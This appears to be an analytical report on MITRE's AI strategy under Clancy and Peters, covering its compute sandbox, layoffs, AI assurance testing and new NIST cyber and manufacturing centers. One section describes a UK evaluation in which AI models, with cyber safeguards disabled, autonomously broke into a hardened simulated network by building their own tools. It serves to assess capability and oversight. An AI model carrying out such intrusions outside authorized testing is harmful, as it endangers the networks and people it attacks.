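Clancy's public statements about AI since 2024 have mostly concerned his old field, wireless communications. In March 2025, MITRE became NVIDIA's founding research partner for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The planned uses included AI agents that organize and protect a network. That October, MITRE (2025) announced a prototype that uses AI to reduce radio interference, and Clancy called American leadership in telecom "a core tenet of MITRE's research strategy".

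In its discussion of the sandbox, the 2026 brochure repeats his 2024 remark about Medicare. It was Meinert who discussed the machine at NVIDIA's conference in March 2026, according to MITRE's *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026). Clancy may still be pursuing the cyber plan, but he does not seem to have reported publicly on its progress.

### General models catch up

General models have become much better since Clancy made his plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

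Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also measured attack, while Clancy wanted to automate defense. An attacker can fail many times and needs only one route that works, but a defender has to pick out a few hostile events among millions of harmless ones. A defensive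 agent that cuts off a hospital's computers over a false alarm may do more damage than a hacker would.

Still, the result strongly suggests that an AI doesn't need special training to use security tools. MITRE could probably give a general model an analyst's tools and written procedures and skip much of the training that Clancy planned. It could also use such a model to attack a sponsor's network, with permission, and fix the weaknesses it finds, much like the automated red teaming in the 2023 paper.

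The case for special training is stronger when the model is small and has to read raw logs. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) simulated attacks, labeled the resulting logs with ATT&CK techniques, and tested three small language models on them. Before special training, the models flagged almost every session as suspicious and were right about 8 percent of the time. Afterwards their accuracy rose to between 90 and 97 percent, though they still differed on rare attacks. Since flagging almost everything was so inaccurate, most sessions were probably harmless, and a program that never raised an alarm might also have scored around 90 percent. The share of attacks caught is therefore a better measure than accuracy. Nobody has yet tested these models on logs from a working network.

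Cost is another reason to keep small models. Suppose a large agency's network produces a billion log entries a day, each 50 tokens long. Processing them with a commercial model at $1 per million tokens would cost $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, which is nearly the price of the sandbox. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read each token, so the sandbox could run the same logs through an 8-billion-parameter model in a little over half an hour a day. The small model could pass the few suspicious sessions to a stronger one, which would investigate them as an analyst would.

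Some agencies will not want to send any of this data to a commercial provider. They could run a general model with downloadable weights on the sandbox instead. In its 2025 tests, AISI found such models 6 to 10 months behind the best on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned that these models might not match the larger jumps since then.

MITRE has what it needs to compare these options. It could have its own hackers stage 50 break-ins on a sponsor's network over a month, then give that month's logs to both its cyber model and the best general model it can run. It could then judge whether sponsors still need a special model by comparing how many break-ins each one catches and how many false alarms an analyst has to clear every day.

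## Peters on adopting AI faster and testing it independently

In public, Peters talks mostly about why the government is slow to use new technology and what research centers like MITRE's can do about it. He cites AI as one example, along with quantum computing and energy, but has said little about how AI systems work or fail.

Peters made an early version of this case in an op-ed for The Washington Times (2025) on February 13, less than four weeks after President Trump returned to office. He welcomed the administration's interest in AI and government efficiency, and offered FFRDCs as partners. His most useful example came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when MITRE helped the Defense Department find off-the-shelf products that could defeat roadside bombs, test them and get them to troops quickly. The tests mattered because soldiers who trust a useless device may take risks they would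 otherwise avoid. In 2026 Peters argued much the same about AI.

### Cancelled contracts and a smaller staff

Agencies had already begun to cancel MITRE's contracts when the op-ed appeared. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reported that they had canceled 11 of them by March 24. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative, valued these at $28.5 million, though its published figures contained many errors. On April 2, MITRE notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people.

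The cancelled work does not look like AI research. FFXnow's *Federal contractors in Tysons, Reston to lay off workers* mentions "visioning support services" for the Internal Revenue Service, a program on neurodiversity in the federal workforce, and work on health equity.

In Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), Peters said that MITRE had drifted into consulting over the years, that he was already moving it back toward "hard engineering", and that DOGE had sped up that move. He also said MITRE had counted on a certain pipeline of work for the year, but the government's new priorities had changed it.

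The numbers support his point about the pipeline. MITRE took in roughly $250,000 per employee in 2024, so 442 jobs correspond to about $110 million of work a year, about four times DOGE's figure for the cancelled contracts. Most of the layoffs therefore probably reflect work that MITRE expected to lose or never to get. It is harder to check whether Peters was already moving MITRE away from consulting before DOGE arrived, because a chief executive would rather describe forced cuts as an acceleration of his own plan.

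MITRE's staff has shrunk by far more than 442. MITRE gave its headcount as nearly 10,000 in 2024, and many descriptions of the company still use that outdated figure. Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025) put it at about 8,000 that September. Two biographies from the summer of 2026 give lower figures: nearly 7,000 in the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Mark Peters* and more than 7,000 in NACD's *Mark Peters*. If these rounded figures are right, MITRE lost nearly 30 percent of its staff in two years, and it does not appear to have publicly explained most of that loss.

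Even MITRE's best-known services can depend on one agency. In April 2025 it nearly had to stop running Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of software flaws, but the federal cybersecurity agency gave the program a last-minute reprieve. MITRE's defense work was more stable. According to Wash100, an awards program for government contractors, the Air Force gave MITRE a $584 million contract without a competition to keep running the National Security Engineering Center. The previous contract was worth $541 million.

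### The 2025 advice on AI research

Eight weeks after announcing the layoffs, MITRE sent the White House its advice on a national AI research plan. The advice came from the company rather than from Peters. Besides the sector regulators and assurance laboratories described earlier, MITRE (2025) asked for seven "Grand Challenges" in areas where private investment was unlikely to be enough. The challenges ranged from drug discovery and chip design to delivering public benefits.

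MITRE also proposed Federal Frontier Labs, where government, companies and universities would adapt commercial AI models and train specialized ones on federal data. It reasoned that every country can use American AI companies' products, so the United States also needs an advantage that others cannot buy. Data that only the government holds could provide that advantage.

The argument is strongest for data that is secret and hard to replace, such as decades of military radar recordings, and weaker for public data, like most weather records, which any country can download. A model trained on secret data would be a valuable target for spies, so MITRE asked for strong physical and digital security at the labs.

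The labs would need large computers, which MITRE thought the government could install within 12 months of authorization. MITRE cited its own Sandbox as an example and suggested that FFRDCs could help organize the Grand Challenges. It was therefore asking for more of the kind of work it already did, at a time when it was losing contracts. The advice may still be good, but an agency should compare what MITRE would charge with what a university or cloud company would charge for the same job.

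### Why working prototypes go unused

Peters explained his views on speed most fully in a January 29, 2026 interview with ExecutiveBiz, *MITRE CEO Mark Peters Lays Out a New Playbook*. ExecutiveBiz is a friendly outlet. Its owner, Executive Mosaic, runs the Wash100 awards, which Peters won in 2025 and 2026, and sells events for contractors. The interview advertised one of these events, where Peters was about to speak, and included no question about the layoffs.

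Peters said that the United States now competes on speed and scale as well as invention, and that inventing something first is no use if a rival puts it to work sooner. None of his answers mentioned AI, but the argument applies to it. He would judge progress by whether new technology regularly becomes a "program of record", meaning a program with an established place in an agency's budget. The standard is demanding because an agency can run dozens of AI trials without adopting any of the systems it tests. MITRE does not appear to have announced that any of the three Sandbox models from 2024 has met this standard.

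He blamed the "valley of death" between prototype and adoption, where projects lack proof of value to the mission, a path to integration and a sponsor for the transition. Suppose a start-up builds an AI tool that predicts which helicopter parts will fail, and it works on a year of records from one Army base. The Army may still not adopt it, because nobody has shown that the predictions keep more helicopters flying, and the tool may not connect to the database that mechanics use. The office that paid for the prototype may have only research money, and the office that would run the tool set its budget before the tool existed.

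A neutral tester can do a lot about the first obstacle. It could take two similar groups of helicopters, have mechanics follow the tool's advice for only one, and compare how often each group flies. It could also find some of the database problems. But it cannot create a budget, although good results might help the Army ask for one. If money and purchasing rules cause most of the delay, better testing will not speed up adoption much.

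Peters also said that FFRDCs absorb uncertainty so that companies can invest with confidence. If ten ideas cost $2 million each to try and only two work, a company that tries all ten has to recover $20 million from two products. If MITRE runs the trials at government expense, the company can invest only in the two that work. Taxpayers bear the risk instead, and in this case they spend $16 million on failures. That can be worthwhile when the public benefits, but it only works if MITRE is willing to tell its sponsor that the other eight ideas failed.

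How fast an agency should adopt AI depends on what happens when the AI is wrong. *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026), MITRE's newsletter about a conference it hosted on buying weapons, reported that speakers preferred "80%" solutions now to perfect ones that arrive too late. An AI tool that handles 80 percent of supply forms and passes the rest to a clerk could be very useful, but one that identifies enemy vehicles correctly 80 percent of the time could get civilians killed.

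### Temporary teams and permanent centers

On July 21, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a plan in *Science* for reorganizing American research (Kratsios, 2026). He wants the government to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions" and to fund new kinds of organization. One is the focused research organization, a nonprofit team that works on a single technical problem for a fixed time and then closes. The projects he has in mind need ten to a hundred people, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. He argues that national laboratories cannot hire flexibly or move fast enough for such work.

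Peters responded in a July 30 LinkedIn essay, which ExecutiveBiz summarized in *MITRE’s Mark Peters*. He supported temporary research teams and asked for more shared testbeds, secure data and common technical standards. Kratsios also wants to open federal testbeds to companies. Peters would organize this work around national problems, with measurable goals and someone clearly responsible for getting the results into use.

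Peters politely disagreed with Kratsios about existing institutions. Kratsios had argued for funding new ones because many problems are too large for an academic lab and too hard to commercialize. MITRE quoted that remark in its August newsletter, *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), and said the premise "resonates with us". But Peters said the aim was to link and adapt the institutions the country already has, not to build new ones. He gave FFRDCs the job of connecting the temporary teams to long-term federal needs.

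Peters has a good case on AI testing. Suppose a temporary team spends five years building a simulated power grid for testing AI controllers, then disbands. The simulation will be out of date as soon as utilities install new equipment, so someone has to maintain it. Kratsios himself considers federal laboratories well suited to building tools and platforms over long periods. But the maintainer could be NIST or a university instead of an FFRDC.

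Peters had been a little more critical in a 2025 speech, warning that declining investment in basic research would seriously harm American competitiveness, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Lunch Keynote From Dr. Mark Peters*. He did not blame the administration for the decline.

### Whether a system can fail the test

In August 2026, Peters said that independent measurement and testing "are not barriers to adoption, they are what enable adoption at scale". He is right that an official who cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones may reasonably buy none. A trustworthy test would let the official buy the good ones.

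But a test can only do this if some systems fail it. Suppose vendors offer an agency 100 AI tools, of which 50 work. A tester passes 45 of the working tools and 10 of the others. About 82 percent of the 55 approved tools work, and the test has been a barrier to the other 45. If the tester passes everything, only 50 percent of the approved tools work, and the agency learns nothing about which ones do.

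Peters does not seem to have publicly given an example of an AI system that an agency should reject, or of a test result that should stop a purchase. According to ExecutiveBiz, his July essay offered independent evidence to support "adoption decisions", which could include decisions not to adopt. MITRE's 2025 advice has a similar gap. It divides assurance research into discovering what a system needs and ranking, measuring and managing the risks. The last step covers ways to reduce risk, but not what to do when the remaining risk is too high.

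The agency, not MITRE, decides whether to ban a system. But MITRE could ask the agency to set a failing score before the test begins, when nobody knows whether a favored vendor will fail. It could also publish how many AI systems it tests each year and how many it advises against, without naming the vendors.

Testing can also slow adoption of systems that work. Suppose an AI tool that suggests routes to air traffic controllers makes no dangerous suggestion in 3,000 simulated flights. Even if the simulation is realistic, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the tool would make a dangerous suggestion in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 flights. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million flights without a failure. A shared simulator that runs day and night could do this much faster than each agency could by itself, which is a strong argument for the testbeds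 Peters wants. Without one, the government has to choose between waiting and accepting more risk.

### Who pays the tester

MITRE has a financial interest in Peters's advice because it provides this kind of testing. In March 2024 it opened an AI assurance lab in Virginia, where engineers can evaluate language models, attack AI systems to find weaknesses and watch people use the systems in simulated settings. MITRE offered "objective, independent analysis" to private companies as well as federal agencies.

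MITRE answers that FFRDCs have no products to favor. In the company's primer on FFRDCs, its general counsel, Julie Bowen, cites the rules against conflicts of interest and competition with industry. Those rules are a good reason to trust MITRE over a vendor that wants to test its own model or a competitor's. But the objection that MITRE gains from more testing still stands, because an organization with no products to sell can still benefit when testing is required.

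Pressure from sponsors may be the bigger problem. An agency head who has promised Congress an AI system will not welcome a report that it doesn't work, and the same agency decides whether to renew MITRE's contract. In its May 2025 advice, MITRE described its perspective as "free from political or commercial pressures". The claim about politics is hard to accept, because agencies had just cancelled 11 of MITRE's contracts after a change of president. The government could reduce the pressure by having a different agency pay for important tests or asking another laboratory to repeat a sample of them.

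### Drones and self-repairing networks

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced two AI centers that MITRE would operate, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST awarded $20 million for the two combined. Spread over two years, this would pay for about 40 people at MITRE's 2024 revenue per employee, if none of it went to special equipment. That is a small team for the goals NIST has set.

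In August 2026, NIST said that the manufacturing center had started a project to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. MITRE (2024) had already listed commercial drones among the technologies in which China had "surged ahead". NIST's announcement gives no starting figure, so a workshop that went from 10 drones a month to 100 would meet the goal without making much difference to the military. To learn whether AI caused any increase, MITRE would need to compare the factory with a similar one that spent the same money on workers and ordinary machines. It should also report the cost per drone and the failure rate.

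The cybersecurity center is to develop AI agents that very quickly detect attacks on power grids, water plants and other infrastructure and repair the damage. This resembles Clancy's plan for AI analysts, but the agents would have less time to wait for human approval. Peters had pointed out in January that the computers controlling physical equipment get too little attention, and that an attack on them can cause physical damage. A badly judged repair could also cause physical damage. For example, an agent that disconnects an infected controller at a water plant may also stop the pump.

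Water and power companies therefore need a say in when an agent may act. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told CyberScoop, in *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, that such centers often leave out the people who run these systems. Brian Abe, who leads MITRE's national cybersecurity division, promised to work with industry and hoped for a very large effect within three years. NIST has since described both projects as two-year sprints.

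MITRE's usual claim to neutrality is weaker here. It operates the centers that will develop the agents, so it would be judging its own work if it also decided whether they were safe to use. It sells no product, but its engineers would want the project to succeed. A different laboratory should run the final tests.

### How MITRE's language changed

Some of MITRE's vocabulary changed with the administration. In July 2024 it asked the next president to make AI audit trails mandatory and fund alignment research. By March 2025 it was asking for "minimal, targeted rules". When NIST launched the two centers, MITRE (2025) wrote about achieving "AI-dominance", and Peters said the centers would help ensure "America's technological and marketplace dominance".

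The government's language had moved in the same direction. Earlier in 2025, the White House renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change CyberScoop linked to a broader shift from safety toward competition with China. MITRE would have had good reason to use its customers' terms even if its engineers' work hadn't changed.

In its August 2024 paper, MITRE had already treated competition with China as central to national security and described core areas of AI as still contested. MITRE also kept talking about assurance, and Peters called for "reliable, secure, and trustworthy AI" in the same sentence in which he promised dominance. In a December 2025 fact sheet, MITRE (2025) still listed climate change risk, a term the new administration disliked, among the problems that FFRDCs work on.
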